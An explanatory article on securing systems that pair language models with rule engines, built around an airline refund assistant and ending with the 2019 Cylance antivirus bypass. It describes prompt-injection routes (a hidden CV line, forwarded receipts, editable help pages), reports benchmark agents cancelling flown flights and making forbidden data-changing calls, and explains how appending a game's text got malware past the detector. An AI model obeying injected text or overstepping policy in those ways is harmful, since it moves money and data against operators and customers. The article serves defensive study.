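# Security of systems that combine hand-written rules with language models

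## What a hybrid system is and what an attacker can reach

A hybrid system is software that uses both fixed rules, written in ordinary code, and a language model to decide what to do and to act. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it read a customer's complaint and write a sensible answer. The rules handle decisions that a company wants made the same way every time, such as who can get a refund and how much. Hybrid systems are often used in customer service. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*, a guide for developers, treats hybrid chatbots as a separate design for handling a mix of predictable and complicated conversations.

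Combining a language model with other software makes an old weakness more serious, because text that misleads the model can then cause harmful actions as well as bad sentences. If the model can issue refunds, for example, the text can move money. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same string of text can be harmless to a chatbot that can only talk and dangerous to an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that can write to a database. Their survey builds on the three traditional aims of computer security, which are confidentiality (keeping information from people who have no right to it), integrity (keeping data, rules and actions correct) and availability (keeping the service running). Roughly speaking, an attacker damages confidentiality by reading a component, integrity by changing it,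 and availability by disabling it.

### From message to payment

Suppose an airline runs a customer assistant on its website. A passenger signs in and types that she booked a flight this morning, but her plans have changed and she wants a refund.

Her message goes first to an intent classifier, a separate model that labels the purpose of an input. The airline uses it to flag attempts to redirect the assistant. Outsiders can rarely inspect the classifier, but they can send it many versions of a message and note which ones pass. Someone with access to its training examples could train it to overlook certain phrasings. A flood of messages could also slow it until it no longer answers in time. If the system fails open, meaning it allows a message through when a check cannot finish, the flood disables the screening. If it fails closed, meaning it refuses the message, the flood disables the assistant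 for every customer. An airline with a sound rule engine further along can probably let this check fail open, but not the check on the refund itself.

Ordinary code then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on tone, scope and policy. It adds passages from the airline's help pages, which it finds using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so passages about similar things have similar numbers. The code adds the passenger's message last.

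An attacker may want to read any of this. Prompt leakage is the disclosure of the system prompt or of anything stored in it, and the damage depends on what the airline put there. A leaked password does far more harm than leaked guidance about politeness, so Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover. Embeddings can also reveal the text behind them, even though they look like meaningless numbers. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) give the example of an eavesdropper who reconstructs personal data from the embeddings of search queries. They also tabulate the ten leading risks that OWASP, a community project on web security, listed for language-model applications in 2025. Prompt leakage and embedding weaknesses are both on the list, well below first place.

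Prompt injection, which ranks first, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV for the screening model to read. At the airline, an indirect injection might arrive in a receipt that an innocent passenger forwards, or in a help page that people outside the support team can edit.

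The model itself consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn input into output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, and an altered copy slipped into the airline's servers would corrupt every conversation. If the airline rents its model from a provider, the provider holds the weights and has to deal with most of that problem. The airline still pays for usage, and an attacker can run up the bill with long inputs and repeated tool use. OWASP lists this as "unbounded consumption".

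The model responds to the passenger's request with a tool call, a structured request to run a function, which here asks for a refund and gives a booking reference and an amount. The call then reaches a trust boundary, which separates components that the airline assumes may misbehave from those that must work correctly to keep the system secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, places the model on the untrusted side however well it has behaved, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. A checkpoint must then examine every request that crosses the boundary. The intent classifier is also a model, so it belongs on the untrusted side too. The rule engine, the rules, the reservation records and the service that establishes who has signed in belong on the trusted side.

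Whether to trust the user is less settled. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) treat the main user's input as trustworthy, as is standard in research on agents, though they concede that this can be wrong. The assumption suits a personal assistant that works for its user, but not an airline's system, where the user may be seeking an undeserved refund.

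If the rule engine allows the call, the refund tool issues the refund. The tool holds a credential for the airline's payment system, and anyone who steals it can issue refunds without using the assistant. A second route to the tool that bypasses the rule engine would be just as dangerous. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving a tool only the permissions its task requires. The refund tool can then only return money to the original card. An assistant that runs code written by its model needs the stronger isolation of a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the code can reach.

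Besides making payments, the system sends replies written by the model, and a rule about refunds does not stop a reply from containing another passenger's itinerary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products, and in all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have.

### How a rule engine reaches a decision

A rule engine is software that applies written conditions to facts and always returns the same decision for the same input. Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine* keeps its rules in one store and the current facts in another. It checks the facts against each rule's conditions, adds the matching rules to an agenda, and sorts the agenda before carrying out the rules' actions.

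US law supplies a convenient rule for the airline. Under eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, a section of the online federal regulations, a carrier must let customers either hold a fare without paying or cancel without penalty for at least 24 hours, provided they reserve a week or more before departure. An airline that chooses free cancellation could write:

```
IF    the request is for a refund
AND   the booking belongs to the signed-in customer
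AND   no more than 24 hours have passed since the booking
AND   the customer booked at least 168 hours before departure
AND   the amount requested is no more than the amount paid
THEN  allow the refund
ELSE  refuse it
```

The passenger booked six hours ago for a flight eleven days away and asks for the amount she paid, so every condition holds. If she had written three days later, the third condition would have failed, and no wording in her message could have changed that, because the time of booking comes from the reservation database.

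The rule's strength depends mostly on where its facts come from. The model supplies only the booking reference and the amount. The customer's identity comes from the sign-in service, and the dates and the price come from the airline's records. If the rule accepted the booking date from the model instead, it would be only as reliable as the model. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, draws the same distinction in a retail example. A discount rule takes the customer's membership tier from an identity token, which the model cannot alter. It takes the order quantity from the model's tool call, so it has to constrain that quantity.

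A deterministic rule also repeats any mistake written into it. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to limit refunds to $500 or less, but the code tests for amounts under $500, so a request for exactly $500 fails every time and the customer loses money. A rule that mistakenly allowed a refund would cost the company money instead.

Real systems hold many rules, and the engine needs a method for combining them. Cedar, the open-source rule language in both Amazon examples, has "permit" rules and "forbid" rules. It refuses any request that no permit rule covers, and one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. Its handling of errors is less intuitive, because it skips any rule that it cannot evaluate. If the faulty rule is a permit, the customer loses a refund and the system fails closed. If the faulty rule is a forbid, the system can fail open. For example,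 if the airline forbids refunds on bookings under fraud investigation and one record lacks the field that the rule checks, Cedar skips that rule, the free-cancellation rule still applies, and the airline pays the refund.

Cedar's designers deliberately made it skip any rule that produces an error. If it instead refused every request whenever a rule produced an error, an application running well on 100 rules could stop working when a faulty 101st was added. The airline faced the same trade-off with its classifier, between a missed check and an outage. Skipping is still the only mode in Cedar 4.11.0. An application can read the error report that accompanies each decision and refuse the request itself. A validator can also catch many such faults beforehand, including a rule that reads an optional field without first checking that the field exists.

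An attacker who cannot get past a rule with persuasive text may still be able to edit the rule or the data it uses. Cedar's security guide advises developers to restrict who can modify rules and to keep potential attackers away from the data used in each decision. It warns against building rules by joining text strings, because anyone who controls one of the strings can rewrite the rule. It also recommends limiting the size of inputs, which could otherwise exhaust memory. Finally, it advises developers never to reuse identifiers. If a rule grants permissions to "alice" and Alice leaves, a new employee with the same username inherits those permissions.

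None of this helps if the rule exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points to an example in the airline section of τ²-bench, a standard test for customer-service agents. The policy document warns the agent twice that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules, so nothing outside the agent enforces them.

### Why models do not separate instructions from data

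A language model receives the system prompt, the help pages and the passenger's message as one sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them.

Earlier systems also mixed commands with data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the industry fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set the structure of a command before any user text enters.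 Narisetty and colleagues explain that this fix does not carry over to language models because software can use a database language's grammar to tell a command from a value, and ordinary prose has no such grammar. David C, who writes that a model only ever predicts the next token, considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally complete fix.

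Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the observation into a theorem. They ask whether a model can guarantee that two inputs with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusals and tool calls, however someone encodes or pads the text. They prove that it cannot if trusted and untrusted text share the model's internal representations. Their argument starts from the fact that a word such as "refund" becomes the same list of numbers whether the airline or a stranger wrote it. Let D stand for the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text, a measure that runs from 0 when the two are identical to 1 when they never overlap. If both kinds of text are equally common, the best possible guess about where a piece came from is wrong with probability

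½ × (1 − D).

At D = 0.9 the guess fails 5% of the time, and only at D = 1 does it never fail. The model also computes its decisions from sums that include the untrusted text. Training cannot guarantee that the gap is closed, because it covers a finite number of phrasings and an attacker can choose from an infinite number.

The theorem rules out perfection but does not establish how often a good model will fail. It also depends on an overlap between trusted and untrusted text. This overlap is plain for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it without deriving it for the model's later internal states, which combine each word with its context.

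Measurements suggest that the assumption is fair. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different source markers and trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity alone, which marker surrounded a passage. They then applied these classifiers to a conversation about gardening in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For the model's own reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning when it was correctly marked, 83% when all markers were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user input, so the text's style had more influence than its marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about the text's source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

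Pant and colleagues exempt a policy engine that sits outside the model and decides on tool calls by itself. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules of this kind can exclude an action altogether, while training only makes it less likely. David C passes on a rule of thumb for designing them, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The second condition of the refund rule applies this to bookings by limiting the assistant to what the signed-in customer could have done alone. A successful injection therefore cannot refund a stranger's ticket, but it can still make the assistant rude or wrong, or cancel a trip the customer meant to keep.

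### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole apparatus. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except its keys. A key here is a small secret that its owner can replace after a leak. Narisetty and colleagues make a similar assumption in their threat model. Their attacker knows the design, including every defence, and revises each attempt based on the previous one, but does not control the weights or the enforcement layer.

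The refund rule passes this test. Its substance is already public law, and a passenger who knows it still cannot change when she booked. The intent classifier does worse, because an attacker who has a copy can privately test phrasings until one passes. Designers should assume from the start that the system prompt is public. That leaves three things that must stay secret: the secret with which the sign-in service signs its identity tokens, the credential for the payment system, and the logins of the people who may edit rules.

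Model weights don't fit the principle neatly. They are valuable enough to guard, but they make a poor key because they are far too large and costly to replace after a theft. An airline can keep its weights secret and still design its system so that stealing them wouldn't enable a thief to get a refund.

### Components, threats and defences

| Component | What an attacker may do | Usual defences |
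|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | Search for phrasings that pass; corrupt its training examples; overload it | Rate limits, monitoring, a deliberate choice to fail open or closed, further checks behind it |
| System prompt | Leak it; override it through prompt injection | No secrets in the prompt; binding rules in code |
| Retrieved documents and embeddings | Plant instructions; recover private text; alter or delete records | Approved sources, labels of origin, access control, encryption |
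| Model and its weights | Copy, alter or replace the weights; run up costs | Access control, signed files, usage limits |
| Rule engine | Edit rules or facts; exploit errors; find a route around it | Restricted editing, validation, refusal by default, a check on every tool call |
| Refund tool | Steal its credential; call it directly; flood it | Least privilege, replaceable credentials, rate limits, transaction logs |

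## An airline agent with its rules enforced in code

The airline section of τ²-bench gives a language model a written policy and a set of booking tools, and relies on the model to apply the policy. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built as many of the policy's rules as they could into the tools as checks and measured what changed. They call these checks symbolic guardrails, meaning ordinary code that applies logic to stated conditions to decide whether an action is allowed. Neural guardrails use a second model to judge what the first one reads, writes or does, so, like training, they cannot guarantee that a forbidden action never happens.

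Before running their experiments, they reviewed 80 benchmarks to find out which rules researchers expect agents to follow, and sorted the requirements of three benchmarks by whether code could enforce them.

### A flight already flown

One rule in the airline policy concerns trips that have already begun. In the system prompt it is a sentence, roughly this:

```
If the passenger has flown any part of the trip, do not cancel it.
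```

Suppose a passenger has flown from Boston to Chicago, decides to drive home, and asks the assistant to cancel the whole booking and refund her. To follow the rule against cancelling flown flights, the model has to look up the reservation, compare each departure with the current time, remember that one rule from a long policy, and stick to it while she argues. If it fails at any step, it calls the cancellation tool, which takes a ticket number and cancels the ticket. Hong and colleagues found that the benchmark's agent can cancel a flown flight this way.

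The same rule can be a precondition, a test that the tool runs before it does anything else:

```
cancel_ticket(user, ticket)
    REQUIRE  the ticket belongs to the user
    REQUIRE  every flight on the ticket has yet to depart
    THEN     cancel the ticket
    ELSE     return an error naming the requirement that failed
```

The tool looks up the Boston flight, finds a departure time in the past and returns the error. The model may try again, but nothing it puts in the call can change the departure time. It can also use the error to explain the refusal to the passenger and look for an option that the policy allows.

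The phrasing of a rule still matters in code. If a departure time is missing, "require that every flight has yet to depart" fails closed, while "refuse if any flight has departed" fails open, much like Cedar's permit and forbid rules. The compiler in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, therefore favours requirements over refusals for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

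The ownership test was weaker in the experiment than it looks here. The benchmark's cancellation tool took only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues added the user's identity as a second argument, which the model fills in. An attacker who misled the model could therefore defeat the test. The refund rule avoids this weakness by using the sign-in service to identify the user.

### How much of a policy code can enforce

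Only specific rules can be written as code, and few benchmarks for agent security and safety supply them. Of the 80 that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no policy and relied on unstated common sense. Under AgentHarm, for example, an agent should refuse to forge a passport, but it is never told that safety outranks the user's request. Another 19 set goals without defining their terms, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Only five gave general rules that could be checked against a record of the agent's actions, and all five concern agents with a narrow job, mostly customer service. Hong and colleagues concede that benchmarks may reflect researchers' habits more than companies' needs, but a company that copied the usual practice would have no rules specific enough to turn into code.

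They then examined three policies line by line. The first was from τ²-bench, and the second was from CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy of this kind, so they had language models write one. After setting aside sentences that placed no requirement on the agent, they judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench. The total was 93 of 126, or 74%, and it would be 86% without the machine-written medical policy.

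Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks. The most common was a precondition that compares the call with stored facts, as in the flown-flight rule. Preconditions alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench. A schema check tests the form of a call, including whether the tool exists, every field is present and date fields contain dates. It would stop a cancellation that lacked a ticket number but not the cancellation of a flown ticket, because that call is well formed. Code can also ask the customer for confirmation itself, so the model cannot skip the question or misreport the answer. A response template replaces the model's account of what happened with fixed text.

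The other five requirements, all medical, needed limits on the order of calls or a way to track where data came from.

### Rules about order and history

The flown-flight rule needs only the current state of the booking. Other rules depend on what has already happened. For instance, a bank must verify a caller's identity before changing an account. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested two places to put that rule in a simulated bank. The first was a state machine, a program that moved the conversation through fixed phases and offered different tools in each. It lowered task success on four of five models. The program also had to infer which phase the conversation was in, and a wrong inference could let an unverified change through. The second was the set of tools that change data, each of which checked for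 a completed verification. With this design, the paper found no unauthorised changes in 467 cases, and task success held up.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, add a proof that the checker interprets its rules correctly. They write policies in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Three operators let a rule refer to the past. "Previous" tests whether something was true at the last relevant event, "once" tests whether a matching event ever occurred, and "since" tests whether a condition has held without a break from some event onwards. An airline could use "once" to require that the agent has looked up a reservation before cancelling it. LeanGuard combines its rules as follows:

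```
ALLOW the call only if
      at least one permit holds
AND   every requirement that applies holds
AND   no prohibition that applies holds
AND   no part of the evaluation failed
```

Under the last line, LeanGuard blocks an action if it cannot evaluate a rule, whereas Cedar skips the rule. If a booking lacked its fraud-investigation field, LeanGuard would withhold the refund, even from an honest customer.

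LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at that moment, and accepts that confirmation only once. If a passenger agrees to cancel one ticket, the agent cannot use the same confirmation to cancel another.

The proof covers only the step from a formal rule to a decision. A language model drafted the formal rules from the airline's prose and people corrected them by hand, so the rules could still differ from what the airline wrote. The proof also assumes that the booking data are accurate and that every consequential call passes through the checker. Consent checks were unreliable in the experiments because a separate model produced the confirmation records from the conversation and sometimes got them wrong.

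On 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, five Qwen models without a guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they made none. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. Successful direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% of attack runs to 5.9%, and indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. Those figures overstate the benefit of the rules, because the agent in that test had permission to read data but not to change any. Telecoms gives a fairer comparison, since its ordinary tasks rarely change data. Successful direct attacks in telecoms fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agent still completed about 75% of its ordinary tasks.

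A policy is stateful when earlier events change what it allows next. A spending cap is a simple case. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If S is the total so far, v the new amount and c the cap, the check allows the transfer only if

S + v ≤ c.

If a customer's daily refund cap is $500 and they have already received $300 today, the code allows at most $200 more. A limit on each individual refund would not stop a customer from splitting one large claim into ten small ones.

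### Policies written for a single task

An airline can write its rules in advance because its assistant does the same job for every passenger. A general assistant that manages someone's email and bank account has no fixed job. It should be able to send money when its owner asks it to repay a friend, but not when she asks for a summary of her inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built mainly at Google, therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model's only input is the request and the tool descriptions. Ordinary code then enforces the policy while a separate model carries out the request.

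If the owner asks to refund whoever sent her money last week, the policy amounts to this:

```
FIRST  list_transactions, and save the result as HISTORY
THEN   send_money, only to someone who paid her last week in HISTORY
       and only for the amount that person paid
```

The policy is stateful because it fixes the order of the calls and takes the permitted recipient and amount from the result of the first call. An instruction hidden in an email cannot change the policy, because the model that wrote the policy never saw the email. The one deliberate exception is when the owner asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list on a web page. Sapien then fetches the page and writes a further policy from its contents, so anyone who can edit the page can influence that policy.

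Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looking for any sequence of calls that the policy allowed and that reached the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks, while a plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, where tasks take dozens of steps and the attacks abuse tools that the task itself needs. Sapien ruled out 65% of the full set of 212 attacks there, and the plain list ruled out 32%.

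This design would work badly for an airline, because a passenger who demanded an undeserved refund would get a policy that permitted it. Hong and colleagues worry more generally that having a model write a policy for each task brings back the unreliability that rules are supposed to remove. Sapien's results give limited support to this concern. Overly loose policies accounted for 2% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon.

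### Whether rules make an agent less useful

The usual objection to strict rules is that they block legitimate work, so the agent finishes fewer tasks. Hong and colleagues tested this by running each benchmark with their checks on and off, keeping the full written policy in the prompt both times. With the checks off, the same code recorded forbidden calls but did not block them.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
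|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero in every row, because the same code defined violations and blocked them. This result shows that the checks ran, but not that they covered everything that mattered. CAR-bench's own policy score, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97, which provides some outside evidence. Both OpenAI models are now old, and newer ones probably break the rules less often.

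Task success rose in every comparison. The airline gains could easily be due to chance, since that test has only 50 tasks, but the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps the model recover, because it identifies the requirement the model missed and lets it try something else. Without the check, the model would cancel the flown ticket and fail the task.

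With LeanGuard, by contrast, average task success on τ²-bench fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only refused calls, a significant drop. When it also explained which rule the call had broken, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the result without a guard. Explanations also raised the number of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 34 to 48, which fits Hong and colleagues' account. With explanations, success rose from 68.8% to 71.2% in the airline tasks but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail, where one rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

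In the read-only test on DTap, a badly chosen rule cut ordinary task success from 53.1% to 12.5%. Of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed only without the guard, 992 failed with it because the system refused to register a patient, and 810 because nobody had given the agent authority to change anything.

Rules can also be faulty, especially when a model translates them from prose. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of the 79 candidate rules that their system extracted from the τ²-bench airline policy. In retail, a clause requiring customers to be authenticated first became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. In telecoms, the system reversed an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and the resulting rule would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests.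 Their compiler repairs or discards rules with structural defects. They found the reversed rule by replaying old conversations and counting how often each rule would have blocked successful work.

After these repairs, the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, without a loss in task success. The 66.3% figure is based on a strict reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%.

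Even correct rules can block legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Attack success fell from 46.5% of 288 runs to zero, but success on ordinary banking tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, for example, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill whose account number appears only in a file. Because the rule doesn't distinguish the genuine account from one that an attacker has written there, it blocks both. In the workplace-chat tasks, tightening one rule eliminated the remaining successful attacks, which had occurred in 15 of 105 runs, but cut success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

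Yu and colleagues trace nearly all of this loss to tasks in which the agent must act on something it discovers by reading. The objection is therefore strongest for general assistants, which routinely do such tasks, and weaker for an airline, whose agent mostly acts on bookings already on file. Sapien suggests that policies tailored to each task can keep the loss small even for general assistants. Across four models, agents completed 43 of 80 Toolathlon runs with it and 45 without. However, average time on the full set of tasks rose from 548 to 679 seconds, mainly because a model takes a couple of minutes to write a policy. The checks written in code took less than a thousandth of a second each.

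### What rules miss

About a quarter of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined could not be enforced in code. Some concerned tone or forbade the agent to make things up. Others required it to gather information in a set order during conversation, or relied on common sense. For example, the airline policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires a judgment about what counts as asking. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but that rule is cruder than the one the airline wanted.

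Ray works out which rules a check can enforce if it runs before each action and cannot undo anything afterwards. Such a check can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at a particular step, which the check can then refuse. A spending cap qualifies because the check can refuse the transfer that would exceed it. A rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission also qualifies. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" does not, because the payment itself doesn't break the rule, and if the confirmation never comes, it is too late to stop the payment. Refusing payments in advance would also block those that were going to be confirmed. An airline has the same problem with a rule that every cancellation leads to a refund, though it could build one tool that both cancels the booking and issues the refund.

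Ray's theorem also assumes that the check has correct information about the conditions in the rule. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers depends on whether the recipient is on an approved list, which code can look up, and whether the message contains personal data, which in Ray's example only a fallible model can judge.

Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to prevent, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, worked through the content of permitted actions, usually a file, message or reply that the agent was supposed to write. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". The agent reads the right files and writes to the right place, so rules about tools, their order and destinations can't block the attack.

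LeanGuard had the same weakness. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it, the harm was in the agent's reply, and the agent changed no data through its tools. Attacks that depended only on the wording of the reply worked in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. A misleading reply can cost an airline money. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which in 2024 had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. A response template with the correct refund terms might have prevented that, but a precondition on the refund tool would not have.

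Rules can also fail when they check only the form of an action. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) separates recognisably dangerous actions, such as a command to erase a disk, from those that look exactly like legitimate work. An engineer who reads a stored password to repair a crashed program may type the same command as a thief. Similarly, a pattern that catches the theft of a database through a bulk export will also block a routine export, because the two differ only in who receives the data and why. Yang wrote an extra set of rules for cloud systems and tested them on held-out actions. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change for database actions (29%), monitoring (59%) or software packages (50%). Language models acting as judges reached about 84% overall on the same collection, though they have their own weaknesses.

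Yang's argument applies to rules that examine only the action. A request to cancel a given ticket looks the same the day before departure and the day after, but the flown-flight rule can distinguish them because it checks the reservation database. Theft is harder to detect this way because databases seldom record a person's purpose. An airline could refuse every bulk export of passenger records that lacks a manager's recorded approval. The code would then only have to look up the approval, but the manager would have to recognise the theft.

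## Cylance antivirus: decision logic that outsiders could read

Unlike an airline's rule engine, which stays on the airline's servers, antivirus software has to run on customers' computers, so anyone who installs it, including an attacker, gets a copy of the logic it uses there. In July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber used this access to study CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought that year. They found a simple way to make it accept known malware. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the whole project took about a week, including the write-up.

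CylancePROTECT combined a trained model, though not a language model, with exceptions that people had chosen. Any system built that way can have the same weakness.

### How the detector scored a file

The detector was a neural network, which Cylance trained on about a billion harmless and malicious files, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the installed version turned each program file into about 7,000 numbers, called features. Some described the file's structure, and many depended on whether it contained particular pieces of text. Three matrix multiplications converted the features into 256 numbers, then another 256, and finally a single score. The product logged this score on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless).

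Another mechanism could then overrule the score. Cylance had stored a few dozen reference points, each representing a family of known programs that it had marked as good or bad. The product described the file with a second set of features, x₁, x₂ and so on, and measured its distance from each reference point c:

d = √((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + …)

If d was below a threshold, the stored verdict replaced the network's. Skylight Cyber could only guess why, but thought the network had probably been misjudging certain programs and Cylance needed a quick fix.

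Accounts of this mechanism differ. Skylight Cyber compares it to a list of exceptions. KuppingerCole, an industry analyst firm, calls it a secondary machine-learning model. The CERT Coordination Center's warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), describes a group of models whose unusual design let it favour trusted software. Each description is partly right, because people chose the entries, as they would for a list, but the product matched files by similarity, as a model would.

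The researchers considered it impractical to get malware through the exceptions directly, because a malicious file would have had to resemble a trusted program in thousands of respects. However, one exception had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed from this that Cylance had also retrained the main network to accept the game, and that the network now gave the game's text too much weight. They added text from the game to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. Its score rose from −852 to 999, and the malicious code still worked. If the researchers' guess was right, the bias was in the network, so deleting the exceptions would not have removed it.

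Cylance had tried to prevent this kind of study by scrambling its code and encrypting the model. But software that runs an encrypted model on a customer's computer must be able to decrypt it there, and the researchers found the key in the product.

### How often altered files passed

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | The ten leading kinds of malware in May 2019 | 100% |
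| Skylight Cyber, reported by Vice | 384 malicious files with the game's text added | about 84% |
| Skylight Cyber | The same 384 files with the text added several times | 88.5% |
| Cylance, reported by the CERT Coordination Center | Attempts to create a bypass in Cylance's internal tests | 50% |

The CERT Coordination Center also gives a figure of about 85%, taken from public reports of Skylight Cyber's work rather than a separate test. The center does not say how many files Cylance tried or how Cylance altered them, so the gap between 50% and 88.5% could reflect different malware, weaker alterations or a different way of counting. Either figure is bad for a defender because an attacker needs only one version that passes. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

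BlackBerry (2019) at first confirmed that the problem could be used to bypass the product's anti-malware component. By 21 July, three days after the disclosure, it said this was "not a universal bypass" and affected one component in certain circumstances. Some altered files did fail to get past the product, so "universal" was too strong. But Skylight Cyber had also run altered files on machines protected by the product, and no other component stopped them. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used hand-written checks, but that the network took precedence. He conceded that Cylance might have "overestimated the goodness" of certain features.

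To repair the flaw, Cylance added checks for tampering to the code that extracts features, strengthened the network to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, had expected a lasting repair to take longer. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance would need to rely much less on text, retrain the network, and remove the exceptions or reduce their weight. He told Vice that Cylance had favoured games for a reason, and that it would be hard to remove the bias without bringing back the false alarms.

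BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) reports a test that the company requested from SE Labs, an independent testing organisation. SE Labs altered common malware using the researchers' technique and others, and the repaired CylancePROTECT detected every version. The next day, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. The two findings are compatible because they concern different products. Skylight Cyber published the list of text that day even though home users were still exposed.

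The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder. It doubted the patch would stop all similar attacks, because attackers had repeatedly fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes them harder to manipulate.

### How one exception can outweigh all other evidence

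Suppose a simple detector adds up points and blocks any file with a total below zero. A legitimate game hides part of its code to deter cheats and monitors the keyboard to read the player's moves. The detector blocks it, customers complain, and the vendor adds an exception that gives 1,000 points to any file containing the game's text.

| Evidence | Genuine game | Malware | Malware with the game's text |
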